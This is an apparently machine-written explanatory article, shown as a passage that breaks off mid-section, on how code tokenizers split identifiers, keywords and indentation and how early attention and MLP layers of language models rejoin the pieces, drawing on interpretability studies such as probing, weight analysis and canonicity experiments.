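# How Code Models Reassemble Split Identifiers in Their Early Layers

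## What is detokenization, and why does code need it?

Detokenization is how a language model joins the pieces of a split word into one internal representation of the whole word. Before the model receives any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of common character strings. A word missing from that vocabulary reaches the model as two or more pieces. This happens constantly in source code, because programmers invent new names and no vocabulary could list them all.

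A Java programmer might name a variable `sortedLst`, which a human reader sees as two words, "sorted" and a shortened form of "list". Meta's Llama 3 models receive the name as "sorted", "L" and "st". The tokenizer splits "Lst" into two fragments that mean very little on their own. The example comes from *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), which measured how such splits affect models' work on code.

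### Grammar tokens and model tokens

Programming languages also have tokens, but of a different kind. A compiler or interpreter first splits a program into the units that the language's grammar defines: identifiers (the names that programmers choose), keywords such as `return`, operators such as `+`, and literals such as `1`. Li and colleagues point out that `x+1` always yields an identifier, an operator and a literal. Extra spaces don't change this. By the same rules, `sortedLst` is one identifier. The words inside it don't matter to the compiler, which only has to match the name to the right variable.

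A language model's tokenizer usually builds its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. The vocabulary starts as a list of single characters. A program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry, so the final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. The number of merges is the only setting anyone has to choose.

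In a toy text that contains "list" five times, "last" three times and "let" twice, the pair s–t occurs eight times, more than any other, so "st" becomes the first new symbol. After two more merges, "list" is a symbol as well. If a programmer then writes `lst`, the tokenizer splits it into "l" and "st", because the two were never adjacent in the toy text and so no merge joined them. Something similar presumably explains how Llama 3 splits "Lst". Current tokenizers often start from bytes instead of characters, and most apply fixed pre-tokenization rules that limit where merges can happen, but merges still depend on frequency and not on word meaning or grammar.

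A model's token may therefore be smaller than a grammar token, as "L" and "st" are, or it may span two of them. Li and colleagues show a tokenizer splitting `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial", so that the first token contains an operator and most of an identifier. If the programmer types a space after the dot, which the grammar allows, the tokenizer keeps "factorial" whole. Renaming `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst` has a comparable effect, since Llama 3's tokenizer then splits the name into "sorted" and "_lst", leaving the second word intact.

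### What one layer does

Every token position in the model has a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2-7B, an older Meta model). The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table and which is the same wherever that token occurs. Some models, including GPT-2, add a second vector that encodes the position. Each layer in turn then adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

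A layer has two parts. The first, attention, consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head moves information between positions. Write x_j for the vector at position j. To update position i, a head

1. computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j at each position j it may look at;
2. forms the weighted sum r_i = Σ A_ij v_j, where the weights A_ij add up to one and depend on how well the vector at i matches the vector at j;
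3. adds W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

The model learns the matrices W_V and W_O in training. In left-to-right models, which include nearly all models that write code, the sum runs only over positions up to and including i.

The second part is the MLP, a small network that reads only the vector at one position, transforms it, and adds the result back at the same position. In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP runs after attention, so its input includes what attention has just added. The Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments, run the two parts in parallel, so an MLP can't use attention's output until the next layer.

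When a name is split, only attention can bring information about "sorted" to the position of "st". An MLP can then turn the combination into a representation of the name as a unit.

### What each position has to work with

The vector at "sorted" can hold information about that token and the code to its left, but it cannot depend on "L" or "st". If the preceding code is the same, the vector is the same whether the programmer wrote `sortedLst`, `sorted`, or another name whose first token is "sorted". The vector at "L" can use the first two pieces, and the vector at "st" is the first that can use all three.

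Before the first layer runs, the position of "st" holds only the embedding of "st", which is the same as in any other split word. Attention heads then copy in information about the other pieces, either directly from their positions or through "L", which may already have received some information from "sorted" in an earlier layer.

A representation of the whole name can therefore sit only at the last piece or at a later token, such as the dot in `sortedLst.size()`. Earlier pieces can still carry some information about the full name if it has appeared before, which matters more in code than in prose because programmers repeat names. If `sortedLst` appeared ten lines up, the vector at "L" may well contain a good prediction that "st" comes next. That information would come from the earlier text, because the "st" in the present occurrence is not yet available at "L".

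The architecture does not require a model to combine an identifier's pieces into one representation, although *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) calls detokenization a prerequisite for coherent later processing. In principle, attention heads in a later layer could read the three pieces of `sortedLst` separately whenever the name matters. Joining them would be more efficient, because a later position could then fetch one vector instead of three, and the MLPs, which process one position at a time, could work on the name as a unit. Whether models do this for identifiers is an empirical question.

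### The end of a name comes late

Even at "st" the model often cannot tell that the name is over. The 2015 version of BPE marked the end of every word with a special symbol. Most current vocabularies instead attach the space to the front of the following word. In *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, Oh and Schuler (2024) worked out how this affects word probabilities. GPT-2 XL's tokenizer splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron", so after "I was a mat" the model has to divide its next-token probability between tokens that start a new word and tokens that continue the current one. Because every "matron" begins with " mat", the model can never give " mat" a lower probability than "matron", even where "matron" makes sense and "mat" does not.

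Oh and Schuler studied English and human reading times, but their argument depends only on how the tokens look, so it should hold for identifiers as well. After "st" the next token could be a dot, a bracket, a space with an operator, or another piece of the name, as in `sortedLst2` or `sortedLstCopy`. The vector at "st" can't use that token to tell whether the name has ended, because it comes one position later. The model can build a representation there of the name so far, along with some expectation about whether more will follow.

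The model can also make the opposite error and treat a final piece as the start of a new word. Busigin and Pinter fed Llama 2-7B the word "advanced" in two artificial splits. With "ad" plus "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token nearly matched those for the unsplit word. With "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which suggests that it took the "d" for the first letter of "draft" or "diet". This is weak evidence about code, because Llama 2 normally receives "advanced" as a single token, whereas Llama 3 normally receives `sortedLst` as "sorted", "L", "st". Still, it shows that a model can have all the pieces of a word in its context and fail to combine them.

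Detokenization is also harder to measure in code. One can compare the split version of "advanced" with the one-token version to see how close they are, but `sortedLst` and most other names that programmers invent have no one-token version.

### How researchers look inside

Probing and activation patching are two common methods in this field. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors, for instance to predict from the vector at "st" whether the name began with "sorted". If the probe succeeds, the vector contains that information in readable form, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Researchers run the model on two inputs, such as `sortedLst` and a name that differs only in its first piece, and replace one internal vector in the second run with its counterpart from the first. If the second run's output shifts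 towards that of the first, the inserted vector carried information that later layers use.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is a loop variable". People usually assign that meaning by looking at the texts where the feature is active, and they can be wrong.

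### Where the idea comes from

The term comes from *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They changed the activation function in the MLPs of their own models to try to make single neurons easier to understand. In most of the model sizes they tested, the share of neurons for which a person could find a plausible explanation within a minute or two rose from about 35% to about 60%. They also noticed that many neurons in the early layers respond to words of several tokens, which they called "de-tokenization". For example, one neuron fires on the "ing" of "Trend|ing" but not on every "ing", so its activity marks the word "Trending". Near the output they saw the reverse. One neuron there fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "st|rag|glers" token by token.

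One of their observations concerns code. Separate early neurons respond to "<" in Python, in chat logs, and in HTML or XML. These neurons distinguish between uses of a single token and don't join tokens together. The paper has no example for identifiers as direct as the "Trending" neuron. Elhage and colleagues called their picture of early, middle and late layers "very preliminary", and later warned that the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly are a poor guide to what it does the rest of the time.

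The term's meaning has shifted slightly since then. The 2022 paper also applied it to phrases like "machine learning", while *From Tokens to Words* (2024) concentrates on single words, the sense that matters for identifiers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and gives the example of "Libertarian", which a model may receive as "Liber" and "tarian". As with "L" and "st", the split ignores how the word is built.

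The term became part of a larger theory with Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They propose that a model works through four stages of inference, in order of depth:

- detokenization, in which early layers combine nearby tokens into coherent units;
- feature engineering, in which the model builds up more abstract information about those units;
- prediction ensembling, in which it turns that information into candidates for the next token;
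- residual sharpening, in which the last layers suppress whatever no longer helps.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this a hypothesis in the abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may overlap within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

Their evidence for the first stage comes from five model families with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 and Pythia models they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The middle layers put up with this surprisingly well, while losing or moving the first layer wrecked the predictions of every model. That fits a special role for early layers, but it is weak support for joining in particular. Lad and colleagues themselves read the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends on the current token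 alone, and on that reading its removal would be a disaster even if no words were ever split. (The reading is itself doubtful for GPT-2, where Kamoda and colleagues found that first-layer attention already favours tokens that are close by and belong together.)

The other two observations are more relevant. Attention in early layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. And in Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 behaves as we would expect from a head that joins pieces of a word. At the last token of a split word such as "shenanigans", it attends most strongly to the word's first token, which it does not do on sequences without such a word. Attention patterns show only where a head reads, so finding out what it copies, and whether later layers rely on it, requires intervening on the model. The examples from Lad and colleagues are also ordinary words, mostly English, so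 extending the finding to identifiers such as `sortedLst` is an inference.

Other researchers have divided a model's layers into stages differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes early layers as statistical guessers that rank common tokens highest before the model has taken in much context. This need not conflict with detokenization, because it describes the next-token prediction one would read out of an early layer, and a layer can be poor at prediction while it assembles words. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adopts a three-stage scheme from the same year that begins with "mixing", the spread of information across tokens. Mixing often peaks early, though in Llama models it can be high in the middle layers too. That peak does not show where names are assembled, because the mixing score is highest when a head spreads its attention evenly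 over all earlier tokens and zero when it attends to a single one. A head that only carries "L" to "st" would therefore score zero.

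## How do tokenizers cut identifiers, keywords and indentation?

Most tokenizers work in three steps, which *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time* (Dalirrooyfard and Ye, 2026) defines formally. The tokenizer first separates out special markers, such as the one that ends a document. It then splits the remaining text into chunks according to a fixed pattern, the pre-tokenization rule. Finally, it applies its learned merges inside each chunk. No merge can join characters from two chunks, so every chunk boundary is also a token boundary.

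A name can therefore be split for two reasons: the rule cuts it, or the merges don't join all its pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer uses GPT-4's rule (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., *TokSuite*, 2026), which leaves `sortedLst` in one chunk. The merges then leave it as "sorted", "L" and "st", though a vocabulary learned from other text might have kept the name whole. The same rule cuts `sorted_lst` before the underscore, so that name can't be a single token, whatever text the vocabulary is learned from.

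### The rules of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI named GPT-4's tokenizer cl100k and GPT-4o's o200k, after their vocabularies of roughly 100,000 and 200,000 entries. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) prints the patterns for GPT-2 and GPT-4, and *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes GPT-4o's. Leaving whitespace aside for now, these patterns treat code as follows.

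| | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | one unbroken run | one unbroken run | a run that ends where a lower-case letter meets a capital |
| What may attach to the front of the letters | one space | any one character except a letter, digit or line break | as GPT-4 |
| Digits | a run of any length | at most three | at most three |
| Punctuation | a run, with one optional space in front | the same, plus any line breaks that follow | as GPT-4 |

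Schmidt and colleagues ran the line `XMLHttpRequest snake_case camelCase CONSTANT` through GPT-2's rule and one of their own. GPT-2's rule ignores capitalization, so it keeps `XMLHttpRequest` and `camelCase` whole, but it splits `snake_case` into "snake", "_" and "case". Their rule follows programmers' capitalization and produces "XML", "Http", "Request", "snake", "_case", "camel", "Case" and "CONSTANT". GPT-4o's rule also splits `camelCase` into "camel" and "Case", but it has no provision for a run of capitals, so it splits `XMLHttpRequest` into "XMLHttp" and "Request".

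GPT-4o's rule cuts at capitals, so `toString` always takes at least two tokens, "to" and "String", even though it is extremely common in Java and JavaScript. A tokenizer with GPT-4's rule can give it one token. Schmidt and colleagues add a second kind of merge to the tokenizer, which can rejoin two neighbouring chunks once each has become a single token. Common names can then become whole again while rare ones stay cut at their word boundaries. They did not train language models to see whether this helps, but *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) reports that the choice of pattern can affect a trained model's performance.

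The differences are easier to see on an actual line of Python, `total = sortedLst.count(max_len)`, indented by four spaces. Applying the three rules by hand gives these chunks, where ␣ is a space in the code and the gaps separate chunks:

```
GPT-2    ␣␣␣  ␣total  ␣=  ␣sortedLst  .  count  (  max  _  len  )
GPT-4    ␣␣␣  ␣total  ␣=  ␣sortedLst  .count  (max  _len  )
GPT-4o   ␣␣␣  ␣total  ␣=  ␣sorted  Lst  .count  (max  _len  )
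```

GPT-2's rule makes eleven chunks, GPT-4's eight and GPT-4o's nine. Each chunk needs at least one token, so these are the lowest possible token counts. GPT-4's rule makes the fewest chunks because it lets punctuation attach to the word after it. This saves tokens, but it also joins an operator to a method name in ".count" and a bracket to half of a variable name in "(max".

The same feature explains why, in Li and colleagues' example, `.factorial` splits into ".factor" and "ial". GPT-4's rule keeps `.factorial` as one chunk, and the merges happen to stop at ".factor". GPT-2's rule would make the full stop a separate chunk, so no token could contain both it and a letter. If a space follows the full stop, the chunk is " factorial", which is common enough in ordinary text to have its own token.

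### Where the rules misfire

Tokenizers treat underscores at the edge of a name differently from underscores inside it. In `max_len`, the underscore follows a letter, so GPT-4's rule attaches it to "len". In `self._count`, the underscore follows a full stop, so the rule groups the two characters as punctuation. The chunks are "self", "._" and "count", so the identifier `_count` begins in the middle of a chunk.

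Python's `__init__`, the method that sets up a new object, has this problem at both ends. All three rules cut `def __init__(self):` into "def", " __", "init", "__(", "self" and "):". If the vocabulary has an entry for "__(", one token contains both the end of the name and the opening bracket. That token is also the only one in the name from which the model can attend to all the name's pieces.

All three rules split names where letters meet digits, so `base64` is at least two tokens. Longer numbers break again. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, GPT-4's rule cuts `username12345` into "username", "123" and "45". If "123" is missing from the vocabulary, the merges leave it as "1" and "23", and the name takes four tokens. Qwen 3's tokenizer, which otherwise follows GPT-4's rule, cuts numbers into single digits. BLOOM, an older multilingual model, has no fixed cut between letters and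 digits, so its vocabulary can contain entries that mix them.

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 patterns handle English contractions in a way that also affects code. They first look for contraction endings, such as the 's in "it's" or the 'd in "I'd", and make them separate chunks. They also match these endings when the apostrophe is really a quotation mark. In Python, `b'data'` is a string of raw bytes, and both patterns cut it into "b", "'d", "ata" and "'". GPT-4o's pattern keeps contractions attached to the preceding word, giving "b'd", "ata" and "'". This only happens when the quotation mark directly follows a letter. In `print('data')`, the quotation mark joins the bracket and "data" stays whole.

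### One word, several vocabulary entries

Because a chunk includes whatever is attached to its front, the vocabulary stores the same word several times. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " at" is entry 379 and "at" without the space is a different entry (Karpathy and Turgutlu, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). BPE also treats "list", "List" and " list" as three separate strings. GPT-4's rule allows more variants, including ".list", "(list", "_list" and a tab followed by "list". Each becomes an entry if it occurs often enough in the tokenizer's training text.

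Every entry has its own embedding, and nothing in the architecture marks " list" and "list" as related. The model has to learn that from how they are used. Suppose a script contains these three lines:

```
list = []
for x in list:
print(list)
```

The same variable appears first as the chunk "list", then as " list" and then as "(list". If the vocabulary contains all three, the name reaches the first layer as three unrelated vectors. So even a name that the tokenizer never splits can require some work in the early layers, though that work is recognising variants of a word rather than joining pieces.

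Longer names can be split into pieces, and the same word can take a different form in each name. The second word is `List` in `sortedList` and `_list` in `sorted_list`, and both differ from the plain `list` that a programmer might use two lines later.

### Keywords

Most keywords are short, frequent and made only of lower-case letters, so BPE tends to turn each one into a single entry early on. A keyword can still have variants that depend on its position. In Python, a top-level function begins with "def" at the start of a line, while a method inside a class is indented, so its keyword becomes " def", with a leading space.

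The splitting rules alone prevent some keywords from ever being one token. All three rules split at underscores, which breaks up C++'s `static_cast`, `thread_local` and `co_await` and PHP's `require_once`. GPT-4's rule cuts `static_cast` into "static" and "_cast", while GPT-2's cuts it into "static", "_" and "cast". GPT-4's rule also separates digits, so the C++ type `char8_t` becomes "char", "8" and "_t". Capitals affect only GPT-4o's rule, which cuts Swift's keyword `didSet` into "did" and "Set". The two older rules leave it in one chunk.

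Whether a tokenizer splits a keyword made only of lower-case letters depends on its vocabulary, and verified examples of current tokenizers doing so are hard to find. Meister found that in the reference solutions to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, every keyword started and ended at a token boundary under all 20 tokenizers compared. This doesn't rule out splits, because the same would be true of a keyword cut into two pieces, provided neither piece contained anything else.

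### Indentation and line breaks

All three rules treat a run of spaces in an unusual way. When the pattern meets several spaces in a row, it

1. matches the whole run;
2. looks at the next character;
3. gives back one space if that character is visible, so that the chunk is one space shorter than the run;
4. lets the remaining space attach to the front of whatever follows.

Four spaces before `print` become a chunk of three spaces and the chunk " print". If nothing visible follows the spaces, as at the end of a file, they stay together as one chunk.

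This rule joins the last space in a gap to the next word, so that the word gets the same token after a long gap as it does in mid-sentence, where most words follow a single space. As a result, indents of four, eight and twelve spaces in code appear as runs of three, seven and eleven.

| Indent | Chunks | Whitespace tokens if each space is a token | Whitespace tokens if each run has an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
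| none | `print` | 0 | 0 |
| 4 spaces | 3 spaces, `␣print` | 3 | 1 |
| 8 spaces | 7 spaces, `␣print` | 7 | 1 |
| 12 spaces | 11 spaces, `␣print` | 11 | 1 |

A model can recover the indentation depth from either form, by counting tokens in one and recognising a particular token in the other. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that splitting four spaces into three and one makes Python harder for a model. Their own rule keeps the four spaces together, so `print` has no leading space and gets the same token as at the start of an unindented line. They have not tested which version works better and leave the question to further experiments.

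The character after a run of spaces can change how the text is split. Python programmers mark some methods with `@property` on the line above. Under GPT-4's rule, an unindented `@property` is one chunk because the "@" attaches to the letters. When the line is indented, the "@" attaches to the last space instead, so the chunks are " @" and "property". GPT-4's rule never attaches a space to a digit, so `x = 5` becomes "x", " =", a lone space and "5", whereas GPT-2's rule keeps the last space and the digit together as " 5".

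The two rules also treat tabs differently. GPT-2's rule attaches only a space to a word, so a tab before `return` remains separate. GPT-4's rule allows any character other than a letter, digit or line break, so a tab and `return` form one chunk. Go's standard formatter indents with tabs, so the first word of a line inside a function can share a chunk with all of its indentation. With two tabs, the first is a separate chunk and the second attaches to the word.

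GPT-2 and GPT-4 group line breaks differently. GPT-2's rule treats a line break like other whitespace, so it shares a chunk with the indentation of the next line. GPT-4's rule attaches the line break to preceding punctuation where it can. The end of a typical Python function header, "):" and the line break, is therefore one chunk and may be one token, and the next line's indentation starts a new chunk. After a letter or digit, the line break is a chunk of its own. Blank lines can still combine into a single chunk, which Schmidt and colleagues also object to.

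### Four treatments of whitespace

The rule only determines which tokens are possible. Altıntaş and colleagues compared 14 existing tokenizers and sorted their handling of whitespace into four types, plus a fifth case, ByT5, which reads raw bytes and has no learned vocabulary.

| Treatment | What happens to a run of spaces | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces all become one space | mBERT, XGLM |
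| Learned | the run is a chunk, and the merges determine its tokens | Llama 3.2, Qwen 3, GPT-4o |
| Manual | the vocabulary has ready-made entries for runs of various lengths | Phi-3, Gemma 2 |
| Individual | each whitespace character is one token | GPT-2 |

Normalizing is the only one of the four that destroys information, and for Python the loss is fatal. Take these two programs:

```
if ready:
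    start()
log()
```

```
if ready:
    start()
    log()
```

The first snippet always calls `log`, and the second calls it only when `ready` is true. After normalization both become `if ready: start() log()`, so no layer of any model could distinguish them. These tokenizers were built for multilingual prose, where losing line breaks and indentation hardly matters.

The other three keep all the whitespace but differ in how many tokens they use for it. Altıntaş and colleagues describe the learned treatment as putting each stretch of whitespace into one chunk. In Llama 3.2 and other tokenizers with GPT-4's rule, however, the chunk leaves out one space when the stretch comes before a word.

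Tokenizers that use the same rule can still differ in whether their treatment is learned or individual. Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, uses GPT-2's rule, yet Altıntaş and colleagues place it in the learned group. GPT-2's rule also puts a run of spaces in one chunk, so its merges could have produced entries for three or seven spaces. They did not, presumably because the text used to build its vocabulary contained little indented code. In the table of indents above, GPT-2 is the column with 3, 7 and 11 tokens. Karpathy and Turgutlu attribute part of GPT-2's weakness in Python to its tokenizer, though in a tutorial and without an experiment.

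Tokenizers can lose other characters besides whitespace. The vocabulary of Google's T5 has no curly braces, which most C-like languages need for every block. Meister accidentally found a similar fault in three tokenizers trained only on English text. Their vocabularies had 224 of the 256 possible byte values and no entry containing "{", and they deleted the missing characters without warning.

### How well do tokens match the grammar?

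*TokEval* is a software library that measures tokenizers without training a model. For code, it first parses a program into a syntax tree, whose leaves are the smallest grammatical units. It covers 15 programming languages and computes four main measures:

- identifier fragmentation, the share of identifier occurrences that take more than one token;
- tokens per identifier, the average number of tokens per occurrence;
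- syntax-tree boundary alignment, the share of leaves that both start and end at a token boundary;
- indentation consistency, the rank correlation between how deeply a line is nested and how many whitespace-only tokens it starts with.

The average number of tokens per identifier can change while fragmentation stays the same. Suppose a snippet mentions `sortedLst` twice and `i` twice. Llama 3's tokenizer splits `sortedLst` into three tokens, so fragmentation is 2/4, or 0.5, and the average is (3 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4, or 2 tokens. Renaming the variable to `sorted_lst` reduces it to two tokens, which lowers the average to 1.5 but leaves fragmentation at 0.5.

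Alignment measures whether a code element's outer edges fall on token boundaries, regardless of how many tokens it is split into. `sortedLst` is therefore aligned even though it is split into three pieces, and a tokenizer that cut all code into single characters would have perfect alignment despite severe fragmentation. In `.factorial`, neither the full stop nor the name is aligned, because the boundary between them falls inside the token ".factor".

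A lower score for indentation consistency, which Meister could compute only for Python, is not necessarily a worse result. For the four lines in the table of indents, one token per space gives a correlation of 1, while one token per run of spaces gives about 0.77 because the token count stops rising after the first level. Yet a separate token for each depth is arguably the clearer signal.

Meister measured alignment on code from StarCoderData, a public collection. The comparison includes two existing tokenizers and dozens that Meister trained with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries. Many of the trained tokenizers have names such as "GPT-4o" or "Claude", but the names refer only to a borrowed split rule, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer ablations*, the page that hosts them.

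Meister had to infer Claude's rule from a service that reports how many tokens a text contains. One test repeated a string and checked whether the token count grew more slowly than the number of repetitions, which would mean that the copies merged inside one chunk. The other compared the token count of two joined strings with the sum of their separate counts. Meister accepted a part of the rule only if both tests agreed and several Claude models gave the same result, but the resulting rule is still an approximation.

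| Tokenizer | Split rule | Text used for the vocabulary | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GPT-4 | Meta's | 0.511 |
| Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o | Mistral's | 0.535 |
| Meister's | GPT-4o | half code | 0.516 |
| Meister's | GPT-4o | mixed, about 15% code | 0.545 |
| Meister's | GPT-4o | English only | 0.683 |
| Meister's | approximation of Claude's | mixed, about 15% code | 0.748 |
| Meister's | GPT-2 | mixed, about 15% code | 0.749 |
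| Meister's | every punctuation mark separate | mixed, about 15% code | 1.000 |

With Llama 3's tokenizer, nearly half of all grammatical units share a token with something else, mostly because of punctuation. Making every punctuation mark a separate chunk raises alignment to 1.000, even though that tokenizer still attaches spaces to words, so a leading space evidently does not count as a violation. GPT-2's rule misaligns a quarter of the units, presumably because runs such as "):" cover two operators. GPT-4o's rule misaligns another fifth. It attaches punctuation to the following word, which is probably the main reason it scores 0.545 while the approximation of Claude's rule, which does not do this, scores 0.748. Cutting names at capitals does not contribute to the gap, because cuts inside a name do not affect alignment.

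Less intuitively, alignment under the same GPT-4o rule falls from 0.683 to 0.545 to 0.516 as the share of code in the training text rises. This is probably because BPE merges frequent strings, which in code include ".append" and a closing bracket with its line break. A vocabulary trained on more code contains more of these strings, which compress programs well because they cross grammatical boundaries.

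Meister's tables do not show how often Llama 3, GPT-4o or the other tokenizers split identifiers, or how many tokens they use per identifier, and they do not break alignment down by programming language. The nearest comparison is with ordinary text, where Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o each split about 20% of English words. Schmidt and colleagues found that BPE turned well over 90% of the chunks in a general text collection into single tokens. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) cites a lower range of 75 to 90%. Both single-token figures include punctuation and very common words such as "the", so they make splitting look rarer than it is for unusual words. Identifiers are probably split more often than English words, since programmers invent names, abbreviate them and run words together, but this is an inference from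 how the tokenizers' rules work.

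## How do early attention and MLP layers join the pieces of a word?

Experiments on English words suggest that models join pieces in two steps. Attention heads in the first few layers copy information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the MLPs then combine it with the information already at the last piece. None of these experiments used source code, so they are only indirect evidence about identifiers.

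### Reading a whole word from its last piece

If a model joins the pieces at the last position, the whole word should be readable from the vector there. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four pieces, and made an equal number of nonwords by shuffling pieces between words while keeping last pieces last. A simple classifier then labelled each sequence as a word or nonword by comparing the vector at its last piece with the four most similar vectors from a training set.

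The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers of Llama 2-7B, but by layer 13 it was right 89% of the time. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last piece of longer words. Those pieces also come from common sequences, so the difference suggests that the model recognizes complete words, not just familiar runs of tokens. The classifier's mistakes were understandable, such as taking the rare word "Unitarianism" for a nonword and "nonwith" for a word.

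A model could tell words from nonwords without identifying the word, so Kaplan and colleagues tested identification separately. They took words that normally have one token, cut them at random into two to five pieces, and fed them to the model after the 100 tokens that preceded them in a Wikipedia text. They then compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the model's embedding table, a variant of the logit lens. Around layer 15, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. For misspelled words such as "develoment", which reaches the model as "de", "vel" and "oment", the closest entry was the correct spelling in only about 40% of cases, even in the best layer.

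Most identifiers have no entry in the embedding table, and neither do rarer English words. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method for getting a model to express one of its own vectors in words. They took the vector from the last piece and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word twice, in place of the word. If the model writes out all the pieces, that vector contained enough information to identify the word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, with a success rate of 64%, and the method worked for 77.4% of the words using a vector from at least one layer.

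Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 22.6% are missing from the model's "inner lexicon", though the model may hold some of them in a form that this prompt doesn't bring out. This is their most relevant experiment for identifiers because it used the tokenizer's normal splits rather than artificial ones.

The vectors can even serve as vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues turned them into new embeddings for multi-token words and trained a small correction to them, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, Llama 2-7B then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when they instead gave each new word the average of its pieces' embeddings, so the vector at the last piece evidently contains information that the average lacks.

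### How attention finds the other pieces

Kaplan and colleagues also measured attention for 5,571 two-piece words in Llama 2-7B. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the last piece attended more strongly to the first piece than a one-token word did to the token before it, but from layer 3 to layer 17 it attended less strongly. Attention to the first piece fell by as much as 90% after its early peak, which fits the idea that the last piece has by then received the necessary information from the first.

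Such measurements depend on the text one feeds in. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by working out from the weights alone what GPT-2's first attention layer prefers. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. Its first layer receives the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector p, so the score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j splits into six parts. Leaving out normalization, these are:

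```
score(i, j) = e_i W e_j  +  p_i W p_j  +  e_i W p_j  +  p_i W e_j  +  b e_j  +  b p_j
```

Each head has its own W and b, which are fixed once training ends. The term e_i W e_j depends only on the two tokens, so one can calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model. When the current token is "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7, out of 50,257, are " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" with it.

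Kamoda and colleagues then compared the scores with how often token pairs occur in web text. Roughly speaking, given one token that actually precedes the current one and another chosen at random, head 7 scores the real one higher 88% of the time. Head 1, by contrast, mostly gives its highest scores to copies of the current token.

The two parts that depend only on position, p_i W p_j and b p_j, together favour nearby tokens. Head 7 therefore attends more to nearby tokens that often come before the current one, which helps it find the rest of a word. Another part, b e_j, increases its attention to rare tokens.

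But tokens that often appear together don't always belong to the same word. When the current token is "Jackson", head 7 attends more strongly to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues also leave open what stops the head from gathering neighbours when the current token is already a complete word. A code model could learn similar associations between pieces that often appear together in identifiers, such as "L" and "st", but we can't determine from GPT-2's weights whether any has.

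### Splitting words on purpose

Finding out which components matter requires intervening on them. Busigin and Pinter did this with 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B normally receives as single tokens. They cut the words into pieces and compared each split word with the intact one. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two vectors:

```
canonicity = cos(vector at the last piece of the split word, vector of the one-token word)
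```

Both vectors come from the output of layer 30, the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers, because the final layer reshapes the vectors to predict the next token. A canonicity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. The same word can have high or low canonicity depending on where it is cut. "Shown" has a canonicity of 0.96 when cut into "sh" and "own", but 0.29 when cut into "show" and "n", after which the model's most likely continuation is "ights", as in "nights". "Median" scores 0.92 as "med" plus "ian" and 0.26 as "media" plus "n".

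In both examples, the bad split begins with a complete word. Split identifiers often begin with one too, which would be a problem if the pattern held for code. But Busigin and Pinter chose these examples for their large contrasts, and the splits are as artificial as "advance" plus "d".

The main experiment uses pairs of split words. Each pair contains one success and one failure, and the two words share a piece:

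- **Same last piece:** "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The embedding at the last position is identical, so the outcome can differ only because of what attention brings from the first piece.
- **Same first piece:** "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention has the same first piece to copy from, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

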